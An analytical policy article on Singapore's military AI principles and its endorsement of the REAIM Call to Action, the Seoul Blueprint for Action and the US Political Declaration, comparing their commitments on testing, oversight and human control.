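# Singapore's positions at the REAIM summits and on the US Political Declaration on military AI

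## Singapore's defence AI principles and the 2023 summit in The Hague

Since 2023 Singapore has endorsed four international texts on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), none of them legally binding. Three came out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM): the Call to Action (The Hague, 2023), the Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) and the Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026). The fourth is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. The Government of Singapore confirmed the 2023 and 2024 endorsements in *Singapore's National Submission on the Topic of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper it sent to the United Nations in 2025. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Singapore among the 2026 supporters.

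Military AI covers far more than weapons. Wichuta Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, listed transport and logistics, decision support, autonomous systems and, at the extreme, "killer robots". Decision support software sorts information and proposes a course of action, which a commander can accept or reject. Singapore's armed forces had such software by 2021, when Aqil Haziq Mahmud (2021), in *Military use of artificial intelligence has potential for 'destruction and disruption'*, reported for the broadcaster CNA that their new command and control system used AI to recommend weapons. Such a system does not fire weapons itself, but a bad recommendation can still lead to the wrong people being killed.

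REAIM covers this whole range. Governments lead the process, and companies, academics and civil society groups also attend the summits. The Government of the Netherlands' *CFP REAIM 2023* (2022) left lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, to other forums. The main one is a group of governmental experts that meets under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. Singapore takes the same approach. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' page *Disarmament* calls the expert group the most appropriate place to discuss those weapons.

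A government endorses a REAIM text by publicly stating its support. Endorsement doesn't require parliamentary ratification, and a government that later ignores the text breaks no law. Endorsing does limit its political freedom somewhat, because other governments and its own citizens can criticise it for departing from its stated position.

### The four principles

Singapore had its own defence AI principles before any of these texts existed. Ng Eng Hen, then the defence minister, announced them on 12 October 2021 at the Singapore Defence Technology Summit, a meeting of officials, companies and researchers. In *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, Ng (2021) named AI as one of three areas with great potential for destruction and disruption, alongside cyberattacks and the contest in space. He drew a parallel with the First World War, when telegraphy and better artillery changed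 the scale of fighting faster than people had imagined.

Ng said armed forces want AI because it can process large amounts of complex data and speed up decisions. He then asked whether anyone could tolerate mistakes that are statistically very rare but kill innocent people or trigger irreversible events, and what safeguards would make the systems robust and accountable. He answered neither question, but he called on countries to develop frameworks together, at the UN and outside it, and praised the AI Partnership for Defense, a US-led group of like-minded countries. He covered Singapore's "preliminary" principles in part of one sentence, listing them only as responsible, safe, reliable and robust.

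The 2025 submission has the fuller wording, in which each principle answers a particular risk.

The "Responsible" principle addresses the risk of emergent behaviour, meaning things a system does in use that nobody designed it to do. Every system must have a well-defined intended use, and developers and users are both responsible for outcomes. On a plain reading, a commander cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software, even though its developers share that responsibility.

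The "reliable" principle concerns errors and inaccuracies in a system's output. Designers should aim for consistent output with as little unintended bias as possible. Systems should also go through testing and assurance suited to their intended use, so a program that forecasts demand for spare parts would presumably need less testing than one that recommends weapons. The government did not say how much less or who would decide.

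Under the "robust" principle, designers should plan for malicious actors who exploit a system through cyberattacks or through adversarial attacks on the AI itself, such as an image altered so that the software misreads it. The principle also requires good documentation of the development process to counter the "black box effect", the difficulty of seeing why a system produced a given result. That requirement would fit at least as well under "responsible", because it is hard to hold anyone accountable for an output that nobody can explain.

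The "safe" principle covers failure in safety-critical settings. Systems should be safe for the platform that carries them and for the assets and personnel around it. The principle does not mention civilians, but elsewhere in the submission the government commits itself to international humanitarian law, which limits how armed conflict may be fought and protects civilians in it.

The government says it consulted defence technologists, military planners, international law experts and policy professionals on the principles. They are no longer labelled "preliminary", and the foreign ministry's page on disarmament repeats them almost word for word as national policy. At the Seoul summit's ministerial roundtable, Defence Minister Ng Eng Hen summarised them as accountability for outcomes, appropriate testing, design against cyber threats from the start, and the risk of failure (Ng, 2024, *Remarks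 by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*).

None of these versions includes human control. The four principles make somebody responsible for what a system does, but they don't require that anyone approve its decisions or be able to stop it. The difference between responsibility after the event and control during it matters for what Singapore took on in The Hague.

### The summit in The Hague

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates attended, according to the Dutch government's announcement, *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (March 2023) reports that about 25 panels were open to the public and that 80 states, many represented by ministers, held a closed roundtable on the second day. Russia was not invited. At the end of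 the summit, the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, announced the Call to Action and plans for a global commission on military AI. The United States also launched its Political Declaration at the summit.

Accounts differ on how many states endorsed the Call. The best-supported figure is 57, the number of entries, including Palestine, on the list published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Just Security gives the same number, as did Ng (2024) at a luncheon during the Seoul summit, in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*. Teeratanabodee wrote "over 50". Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, spoke of more than 60 countries, as did the Reuters report that ran as the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. The higher figure probably comes from Hoekstra's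 speech.

The United States, China and Singapore are all on the Dutch list of countries that endorsed the summit's call to action. Of the ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), only Singapore and Malaysia are on it. Just Security reports that India, Brazil and South Africa attended the summit but did not endorse the call. Because the United States and China both endorsed it, Singapore, a small state that deals closely with each, could join without seeming to pick a side. That may have made the decision easy, though no Singaporean official is on record giving it as a reason.

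No public record has come to light of who represented Singapore in The Hague, or of any national statement there. One may well exist in a delegation list or an archive. The Government of the Netherlands' *Wrap up video REAIM Conference 15-16 february 2023* (2023) shows no Singaporean official, but a highlights reel proves little. Ng met the Dutch defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, at the Munich Security Conference within days of the summit. The press release on that trip, MINDEF's *Defence Minister Dr Ng Eng Hen Reaffirms Strong Defence Ties with Counterparts* (2023), has no mention of REAIM. (MINDEF is Singapore's Ministry of Defence.)

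At Singapore's own defence technology summit in March 2023, weeks after The Hague, ministers had two good chances to tell a defence audience about the Call to Action they had signed up to, but took neither. Zaqy Mohamad (2023), in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Mr Zaqy Mohamad*, discussed AI and other technologies with both civilian and military uses but did not mention the Call to Action. A day later Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, welcomed the new US declaration as a positive move but did not name REAIM (Wong, 2023, *DPM Lawrence Wong at the 4th Singapore Defence Technology Summit*). These omissions do not show reluctance, given that Singapore hosted REAIM's consultations for Asia within a year.

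The Singaporeans documented as taking part in the summit were from a think tank, the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS). It ran a panel on AI in defence innovation and a workshop on trustworthy governance, neither of which was a government statement.

### What the endorsers agreed to

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has 25 numbered points. In the first 16 the endorsers set out what they accept about military AI. The other nine consist mainly of requests, addressed to states and also to companies and researchers. For a state, the practical content comes down to this:

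- develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI (point 19);
- build up knowledge through research and training, and exchange good practices with other states (points 14 and 18);
- see that personnel who use AI understand its limits, including possible bias in the data (point 13);
- handle data lawfully, with protection and quality control from the early design phase (point 10);
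- keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions (point 6), with safeguards and oversight that take account of how little time and capacity people may have (point 12).

The endorsers also admit that they cannot fully anticipate the consequences of military AI. In point 8, they say that states may fall behind militarily if they adopt AI late, but may cause unintended harm if they adopt it without enough testing. Ng described a similar dilemma in his speech.

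The endorsers mostly "recognise", "invite" and "encourage" rather than commit to act. Point 6 comes closest to a promise about their own armed forces, but there they only "will work to ensure" human responsibility. The statement sets no deadline, requires no reporting and assigns nobody to check compliance. It never uses the word "weapon", and it refers to international law in general but not to international humanitarian law by name. Reuters reported that human rights experts and academics complained at the time that the statement was not binding and failed to address concerns such as AI-guided drones.

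Just Security published a more favourable analysis, which describes the Call as unspecific about concrete measures and cautious in its commitments, but politically significant because of the number of states that agreed to keep the subject on the international agenda. That assessment seems right, if incomplete. Getting the United States and China to support the same text on military AI had some value, and a stricter text might well have lost the support of one of them.

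Point 19 of the call to action required nothing new of Singapore, whose defence AI principles were already sixteen months old. Point 6 closely matches the "responsible" principle. But the four principles don't include human oversight or the training of users, so Singapore would have had work to do on both if it took its endorsement seriously. Wong's speech in March suggests that human oversight was still an open question for him. He asked how much control humans should have over autonomous devices and how that should change with context, and said there were no easy answers.

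### The RSIS critique, applied to Singapore

Teeratanabodee, a senior analyst at RSIS, published her commentary on 23 March 2023, the day of Wong's speech. She thought the Call was a significant effort but criticised it because it had no concrete plans, it did not distinguish between kinds of military AI, and states had drafted it without the other groups whose involvement they repeatedly recommended.

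On plans, she complained that merely inviting states to cooperate or write strategies might be too weak for so urgent a problem. South Korea was already preparing the second summit, so governments could have agreed to bring roadmaps to it and let the others check their progress. This criticism applies only partly to Singapore, which had done what point 19 invites before the invitation was made, but with principles rather than a roadmap. The government says that its four principles have informed the development, testing, training and deployment of military AI, but the submission contains no example, date or standard by which an outsider could check. Armed forces have good reasons to keep the details of their systems secret, but a timetable for putting the principles into practice would reveal very little.

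She argues that rules for killer robots ought to differ from rules for logistics software. The drafters acknowledge different applications and contexts in points 7 and 21 but set no separate rules for them. Singapore's principles have the same gap, with one set of four covering everything from supply to targeting. They do call for testing to a level that suits the intended use, which leaves room for gradation. But they leave open whether a system that recommends weapons, which Singapore has had since 2021, counts as routine decision support or as something close to a weapon.

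According to Just Security, the Dutch government held regional consultations with states, exchanges with industry and an expert workshop before the summit, so outsiders had some early say even if they had no hand in drafting the Call to Action. Singapore's part in the drafting is not documented. For its own principles, Singapore consulted people beyond the military and civil service, but its published list of those consulted includes no civil society groups, and no commercial AI companies unless "defence technologists" covers them. Wong said that governments, industry and civil society must work together to set international norms for AI. The Call to Action did not meet that standard and, judging by the published list, neither did Singapore's principles.

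## Singapore's endorsement of the US Political Declaration

The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action, but the Political Declaration was a US text that China did not join. Singapore endorsed it anyway, earlier than most other endorsers.

US officials unveiled the Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023. No other government publicly signed it for more than eight months, which the Washington think tank CNAS, in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), called the first draft's main failing. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris, in Britain for a summit on AI safety, announced that 31 states had joined. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) lists Singapore among these first endorsers, with Japan the only other one from East or Southeast Asia. South Korea and the Netherlands, the two governments behind the Hague summit, joined between then and 13 November,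 when the US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 states besides the US, again including Singapore. Malaysia, the other Southeast Asian endorser of the Call to Action, is on neither list.

The exact date of Singapore's decision is not public. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, dates the revised text to 9 November, eight days after Harris's announcement, so the first endorsers had presumably agreed to a draft.

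Wang described China as "notably absent" in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. Analysts told Wang that Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its own military options. Russia, India, Israel, Brazil and Saudi Arabia had also not joined as of March 2024, according to Blaze Media's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, told reporters that the endorsers were a "hodgepodge of nations" and that the countries whose military AI was most worrying had not joined. That is a fair criticism of the Declaration as a way to restrain China or Russia, but a weaker criticism of Singapore's decision to join, because the text is about how each state runs its own armed forces.

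### The ten measures

The November text has ten measures, A to J, and six commitments. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published an official copy, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The most useful guide to the text's wording is *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary. It was written by Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy who helped develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army who did not. They wrote it partly to promote the Declaration, so it is good evidence of what the Americans meant but weaker evidence of what Singapore thinks it agreed to.

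The US Political Declaration uses "military AI capabilities" to cover weapons, decision support, intelligence analysis, payroll and software that helps choose whom to promote. The term therefore includes Singapore's command and control system, which recommends weapons to commanders.

Some of the measures concern institutions. Armed forces should adopt and implement the Declaration's principles (A). States should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI within international law, and should consider how AI could help protect civilians (B). Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure or misuse would have grave consequences (C). Steene and Jenks argue that general supervision of a defence ministry does not satisfy C. They give the example of the Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials, with some exceptions,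 to review a system before formal development starts and again before troops receive it.

Other measures concern the people who build and use the systems. Relevant personnel should take "appropriate care" (E), and anyone who uses a system or approves its use should have enough training to understand what it can and can't do (G). G is partly meant to reduce automation bias, the habit of agreeing with a machine without thinking. This is an obvious danger with software that recommends a course of action, because a commander who can reject its recommendations but always accepts them provides no check on it.

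States should also take active steps to minimise unintended bias (D). Steene and Jenks explain that the word "unintended" leaves room for deliberate bias. For example, an army short of air defence officers might build promotion software that favours them. They add that nobody could meet a standard of eliminating bias altogether. Under F, defence personnel should be able to understand and audit a system's methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. On Steene and Jenks's reading, F gives no access to anyone outside the defence establishment, such as a parliament or a journalist.

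The remaining measures are more technical. Systems should have explicit, well-defined uses (H). States should test them rigorously for those uses throughout their lives, and monitor any that keep learning after deployment (I). Systems should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that does not behave as intended (J). Steene and Jenks say that testing should be more rigorous and safeguards stronger when a failure could do more harm. This partly answers Teeratanabodee's complaint about the Call to Action, that logistics software and killer robots need different rules, because the Declaration's single set of rules would apply more strictly to the more dangerous systems.

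### The six commitments

The measures are things that states "should" do. The commitments are things that endorsing states "will" do:

- implement the measures;
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation;
- support other efforts towards responsible and lawful military use of AI;
- keep discussing the subject with one another;
- promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add to them;
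- engage the rest of the international community, including in other forums.

The first commitment turns all ten "shoulds" into a political promise, though not a legal one. On paper, Singapore therefore promised more by endorsing the Declaration than it did in The Hague. The Declaration also mentions weapons and international humanitarian law, which the Call to Action does not.

The declaration's weakness is that each state decides for itself what is "appropriate", a word that recurs throughout the text. Steene and Jenks give a rough test for appropriate safeguards, but none for appropriate information. The declaration sets no reporting format or deadline and assigns nobody to check compliance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) criticised the February version as inadequate to address the risks of lethal autonomous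 weapons. The same objection applies to the November version, which covers such weapons without prohibiting any of them.

### What changed between February and November

The February version, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* sets out in full, had twelve points. One was that states should keep humans in control of every action critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated this as a central proposal. The November version does not mention nuclear weapons. Steene and Jenks do not explain the deletion, and CNAS urged Washington to keep seeking agreement on the point. The change had little direct effect on Singapore, which has no nuclear weapons.

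Some less conspicuous edits are more relevant to Singapore. In the February text, "appropriate care" included appropriate levels of human judgment. The November text dropped that reference and mentioned human judgment mainly in the measure on training, as something personnel should be equipped to exercise. Steene and Jenks take this to mean that operators and commanders must actually exercise it, a stronger reading than the words require. The drafters also dropped the call for states to publish their principles, which made little difference to Singapore because it had announced its own in 2021. They also removed a line about applying the practices to exports of military AI, which might have been a complication for a country with its own arms industry.

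The November text added references to automation bias and to using AI to protect civilians, so not every edit weakened it. But it also limited who might do the auditing, whereas the February text called for "auditable" methods without such a limit.

### The measures beside Singapore's principles

Singapore's own principles overlap heavily but unevenly with the Declaration. The table compares the Declaration's ten measures with Singapore's four principles as the government worded them in 2025, well over a year after it endorsed the Declaration.

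| Measure in the Declaration | Nearest wording in Singapore's four principles |
|---|---|
| A. Adopt and implement principles | The four principles themselves |
| B. Legal reviews or similar steps | None |
| C. Senior oversight of high-consequence systems | None |
| D. Minimise unintended bias | "Reliable": the same aim in nearly the same words |
| E. Appropriate care by personnel | "Responsible", in part: developers and users are responsible for outcomes |
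| F. Methods, data and documents that defence staff can audit | "Robust", in part: a well-documented development process, but no audits |
| G. Training for those who use systems or approve their use | None |
| H. Explicit, well-defined uses | "Responsible": well-defined intended uses |
| I. Rigorous testing throughout a system's life | "Reliable": testing to a level that suits the intended use |
| J. Safeguards against failure, including a way to switch systems off | "Safe", in part: safety for platforms, assets and personnel, but no off switch |

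This comparison covers published texts, not what Singapore's armed forces do. They may well conduct legal reviews and put senior officials in charge of risky systems under unpublished rules, and it would be surprising if they did not train the people who use their command software. The government says its principles have informed "training", among other things, but that could mean training soldiers or AI models. It also commits to international humanitarian law but does not name legal reviews as the means of complying.

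Singapore's principles are close to the Declaration on how to build and test a system, but they barely cover legal review, approval by senior officials, or training operators to recognize when not to trust the system. They are more specific about attacks on the AI itself, whereas the Declaration refers only to security in general.

The most important difference between the Declaration and Singapore's national principles is probably the off switch, listed in Measure J as an example of a safeguard. If Singapore takes its endorsement literally, it has accepted an element of human control that its own principles leave out.

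### What Singapore has said and published

No Singaporean official appears to have explained in public why the country endorsed the Declaration. Wong welcomed it in March 2023, but that was the earlier version, with the nuclear clause, and he was not announcing a decision. Singapore's 2025 submission to the UN records the endorsement in a single sentence. Ng included the Declaration in a list of initiatives that Singapore backs at a February 2025 roundtable on "allied" AI, organised by the Aspen Strategy Group and Amazon Web Services. He then said it was still unclear whether the world could agree on civilian uses of AI, "let alone military", but gave no reason for joining the Declaration. He had given a reason for supporting the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action when he praised its "action-oriented guidelines" for armed forces in MINDEF's *Dr Ng* (2024).

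Singapore's part in the follow-up is also unclear. The endorsing states first met on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland, behind closed doors, as Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out responsible AI* (2024) reported beforehand. The university's security studies centre, which co-hosted the meeting, counted 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online, and put the number of endorsers at 54 (CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI in the* (2024)). According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), 46 of the governments present had endorsed the Declaration and 14 were observers. Several endorsers therefore did not attend, and neither account shows whether Singapore was one of them.

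The meeting set up three working groups and divided measures B to J among them. The US and Bahrain led the group on "assurance", which covered well-defined uses, testing and safeguards. Canada and Portugal led "accountability", which covered care, auditable documentation and training. Austria led "oversight", which covered legal reviews, senior officials and bias. Singapore led none of the groups. CISSM names South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands among the "numerous" states that briefed the others on their national policies, but doesn't name Singapore. Singapore may have given a briefing that the write-up doesn't mention, or joined a working group later, since the groups were open to any interested endorser, but there is no public evidence that it did either. That is a pity, because the accountability and oversight groups were working on the subjects that Singapore's principles leave out.

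There appears to be no published account of how Singapore has implemented the ten measures. Singapore has met the first half of the second commitment by making its endorsement public. On the second half, which concerns information about implementation, it has said only that its principles have informed its approach to military AI, without mentioning the Declaration's measures. Secrecy can explain only part of this, since militaries can publish some information about how they apply their principles. The Pentagon, for example, put a Responsible AI Toolkit online in November 2023 to help officials apply its own principles, and its staff demonstrated the toolkit in Maryland.

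### Defence ties with the United States and France

Singapore gave no reason for endorsing the Declaration, but its close work with the US military may partly explain the decision. *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021), from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, records that Singapore joined the AI Partnership for Defense in May 2021 with Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the group to 16 members. Members compare how they adopt AI, and their earliest meetings covered ethics principles. By 13 November 2023, 14 of the 16, including the US itself, had backed the Declaration; the exceptions were Israel and Norway. Singapore's endorsement was therefore to be expected, given its existing commitments.

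Singapore may also have had a practical motive. Stephanie Culberson, then head of international affairs at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that different armed forces need a shared ethical framework to be interoperable, or able to work together. Singapore's forces train in the United States and are buying American F-35 aircraft, so shared rules on AI would be useful to them. This is an inference that no official has confirmed.

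Cooperation became more concrete after the endorsement. On 31 May 2024 the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on defence innovation (MINDEF's *Factsheet* (2024)). In mid-July they added a statement of intent on data, analytics and AI, which Brigadier-General Yew Chee Leung signed for Singapore and Radha Iyengar Plumb, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, signed for the US. MINDEF's *Singapore and the US Reaffirm Excellent and Long-standing Bilateral Defence Relations* (2024) lists responsible AI, quality data and talent management among the areas of collaboration. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, said the statement would strengthen interoperability and promote responsible use, according to Vergun (2024), in *U.S., Singapore Cooperate on Data Analytics, Artificial Intelligence*. Ng instead emphasised adoption, saying he was glad that the two countries were working to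 "accelerate and scale AI adoption in military applications". MINDEF's release does not mention the Political Declaration.

Less than three weeks before the July signing, Singapore had also concluded an agreement on civilian AI with China, according to Breaking Defense's *US, Singapore boost artificial intelligence ties after small nation made earlier agreement* (2024). The agreement covers data flows and rules for AI development rather than defence, but Singapore would probably not have signed it if it wanted to align with Washington on AI in general.

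Singapore's military AI work with France is at least as substantial as anything it has announced with the US. In April 2023, before the endorsement, the two defence ministries agreed to set up a joint AI laboratory, MINDEF's first in Singapore with a foreign partner. MINDEF's *Singapore and France Defence Ministries to Establish First Joint R&D Lab* (2023) lists possible projects, including software that scans video feeds for threats and software that summarises reports. In March 2025 MINDEF and two defence research bodies began working with the French company Mistral to adapt its large language models for decision support and mission planning, according to DefenseMirror's *Singapore's Defence Ministry Partners with France's Mistral AI to Develop Generative AI* (2025). The Asia Pacific Defence Reporter has reported that this work has since expanded to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks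 in several steps, and to autonomous navigation for drones.

In May 2025, Singapore and France signed a letter of intent extending the laboratory's work to autonomous systems and to verification and validation, which check that an AI system meets its specification and does its intended job (MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2025)). Of Singapore's public actions, this is about the closest to carrying out measure I on testing, though MINDEF does not present it that way.

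The French projects show that Singapore spreads its defence AI partnerships beyond the US, but they don't make it neutral between Washington and Beijing, because France is a US ally and was among the first endorsers. Together with the Chinese agreement, the projects make it hard to read the endorsement as a sign of general alignment with Washington. It looks more like a step that required little of Singapore and suited an existing partnership and principles it already held.

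### The Declaration under the Trump administration

The endorsers were due to meet again in 2025 but apparently never did. In February 2026, Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy wrote in Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* that the process had stopped with the change of US administration in 2025, after one plenary meeting and the creation of the working groups. The same month, Horowitz and Kahn referred in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* to the capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration.

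The United States, the Declaration's first sponsor, has in effect stopped sponsoring it, although no official US statement withdrawing or reaffirming the text has come to light. The administration's wider policy is consistent with the experts' accounts. Vestner and Cleobury note that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". The strategy's only limit on the use of AI is that it be lawful.

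Singapore has not followed. Ng cited the endorsement in February 2025, less than a month after President Trump took office, as did the government in its UN submission that year. Singapore's defence relationship with Washington has continued. Officials discussed cooperation on defence technology in November 2025 (MINDEF's *Singapore and the US Strengthen Defence Relations Through Strategic Security Policy Dialogue*), and the new defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, met his American counterpart, Pete Hegseth, in May 2026 (MINDEF's *US Secretary of War Meets with Minister for Defence* (2026)).

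The American retreat affects some of Singapore's six commitments more than others. Singapore can still implement the measures and publish information about them, because neither depended on Washington. Continuing the discussions and refining the measures is harder when nobody convenes the endorsing states. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM take over some of the capacity-building work, with the middle powers that created REAIM leading. Singapore is better placed in REAIM than it ever visibly was in the American process, since it had already co-hosted REAIM's consultations for Asia by the time the endorsers met in Maryland.

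## The 2024 Asian consultations and the Seoul summit

MINDEF hosted REAIM's consultations for Asia on 26 and 27 February 2024, with the Netherlands and South Korea as partners. This was the first of five regional rounds before the Seoul summit, with the others held in Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online. RSIS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which is based in Geneva, organised the Singapore round. According to RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024), Singapore and 14 other countries sent officials who work on defence and foreign affairs. Ng later said that China, India and other ASEAN members had sent representatives. The group was therefore politically wider than the Asian endorsers of the Call to Action, which India and most of ASEAN had not endorsed.

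Brigadier-General Frederick Choo, soon to become MINDEF's deputy secretary for policy, gave the keynote. He argued that countries must be aware of AI's risks if they want its benefits, and that much work remained on governance and norms, which needed an "all-hands approach" both between nations and within them. His point about work within nations identified a real problem. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports that when the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) consulted governments again in 2025, many felt that the defence sector had been left out of the conversation, and some said that separate invitations to different ministries had caused friction at home. In Singapore, by contrast, the defence ministry was the host.

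Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher, attended all five rounds in 2024 and described them in a report published that September. The Singapore round began with a one-day forecasting exercise, in which participants worked through policy problems in specific scenarios. Scenarios at the in-person rounds included buying AI surveillance systems from abroad and making military decisions under tension and time pressure. Governments then discussed their national approaches, how international humanitarian law applies, what helps or hinders cooperation, and what should come next.

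Afina (2024) found in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* that maritime security was a particularly central and contentious subject in Asia. Governments wanted AI to help them protect their sea borders. They were also interested in autonomy because a vessel far out at sea may have no reliable link to a human operator. They insisted on robust acceptance tests for off-the-shelf equipment from foreign suppliers, because a system developed elsewhere may behave unexpectedly in local waters.

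The Asian governments disagreed about which risks to prioritize. Some worried most about malicious actors getting hold of the technology, some about the humanitarian impact, and some about nuclear and regional stability. They also disagreed about prohibitions. Some wanted to ban certain uses, such as highly destructive ones, while allowing systems meant only to "neutralize" an adversary. Others wanted to judge case by case and feared that blanket bans would lose AI's benefits. Asian states put great emphasis on realistic monitoring and enforcement, with technical experts supplying the evidence, but the text that emerged from Seoul six months later has no enforcement provisions. Afina doesn't name the states behind any of these views, so Singapore's own contribution is unknown.

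### The Blueprint for Action

Singapore co-hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024 with South Korea, the Netherlands, Kenya and the United Kingdom. According to the Singapore Ministry of Defence's *Minister for Defence Attends 2nd REAIM Summit* (2024), participants came from 96 countries. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had predicted in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) that the summit was "unlikely to deliver".

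South Korea drew on the regional consultations for the outcome document, the Blueprint for Action. A few governments told UNIDIR they had discussed the draft online before the summit, while a few others said they first saw it in Seoul. As a co-host, Singapore presumably saw the draft early, but its role in the drafting is not public.

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has 20 points, on AI's effects on peace and security, on responsible use, and on future governance. It is more specific than the Call to Action and refers to international humanitarian law by name, but its endorsers mostly "recognize", "stress" and "encourage". They "commit" in only three points (10, 16 and 20). Two of these commit them to further dialogue, and the third to cooperation on capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less expertise.

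The text gives less detail on risk assessment than some of its supporters suggested. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that it laid out what kind of risk assessments should be made, according to Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. Point 3 lists sources of risk, such as design flaws, biased data, misuse and escalation. Point 4 lists five applications that could deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat operations, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The text gives no method for assessing any of these.

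By endorsing the Blueprint, Singapore's government accepted point 4, under which software that supports combat decisions may be a high-impact use of AI. This matters because Singapore's own principles do not settle how to treat software that recommends which weapons to use.

Point 9, on human involvement, also goes beyond Singapore's principles, which don't require human control. The endorsers acknowledge that responsibility can never pass to machines and that personnel should be able to understand and trace a system's outputs. They also agree that "appropriate human involvement" must continue throughout development, deployment and use, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. As with the US Political Declaration, each government decides what is appropriate.

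Confidence-building measures are steps governments take to reassure one another, such as sharing information or keeping a crisis line open, so that nobody mistakes an accident for an attack. In point 11, the endorsers encourage such measures, along with legal reviews and exchanges of good practice, but they don't specify which measures to take or who should start.

In point 5, on weapons of mass destruction, the endorsers stress the need to prevent AI from helping states or terrorist groups to spread such weapons. They also call it "especially crucial" to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" is the more demanding requirement because it seems to extend human control beyond the launch to the warnings and intelligence that reach a leader. The United States had removed a similar provision from its own declaration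 ten months earlier, yet it endorsed this one. According to Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, South Korean officials said that the content of the two documents is otherwise much the same.

The Blueprint lost some support because of its nuclear provision. Afina reported that several Latin American and Caribbean governments, whose region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, feared that such language could legitimise nuclear weapons. The drafters had tried to prevent this objection by adding that the provision did not prejudice the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Singapore, which has no nuclear weapons, could easily accept the provision.

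The endorsers also did not agree to slow AI development. In point 12, they stress that responsible AI work can proceed in parallel with research and development and does not hamper it.

### The endorsers and China's refusal

On 10 September 2024, the day the summit ended, 61 countries supported the Blueprint, according to a South Korean document cited in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024). This is consistent with the "over 60" in MINDEF's release. The Blueprint had only slightly more supporters than the Call to Action, which had 57, and the next REAIM text, in 2026, had fewer than the Blueprint.

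Singapore was one of only three ASEAN countries to endorse the Blueprint for Action, along with Brunei and the Philippines, according to RSIS research fellow Manoj Harjani's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (January 2025). Malaysia, the only ASEAN country besides Singapore to endorse the Call to Action, evidently did not endorse the Blueprint.

China was one of roughly 30 countries that sent a government representative but did not endorse the Blueprint, according to Reuters. Ma Shengkun, a deputy director general in the foreign ministry's arms control department, led its delegation. Mao Ning, a ministry spokesperson, said China wanted states to reach consensus through dialogue and build an "open, just and effective mechanism" for security governance (Global Times, 2024). In that statement, she addressed how states should negotiate and did not identify a fault in the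 Blueprint.

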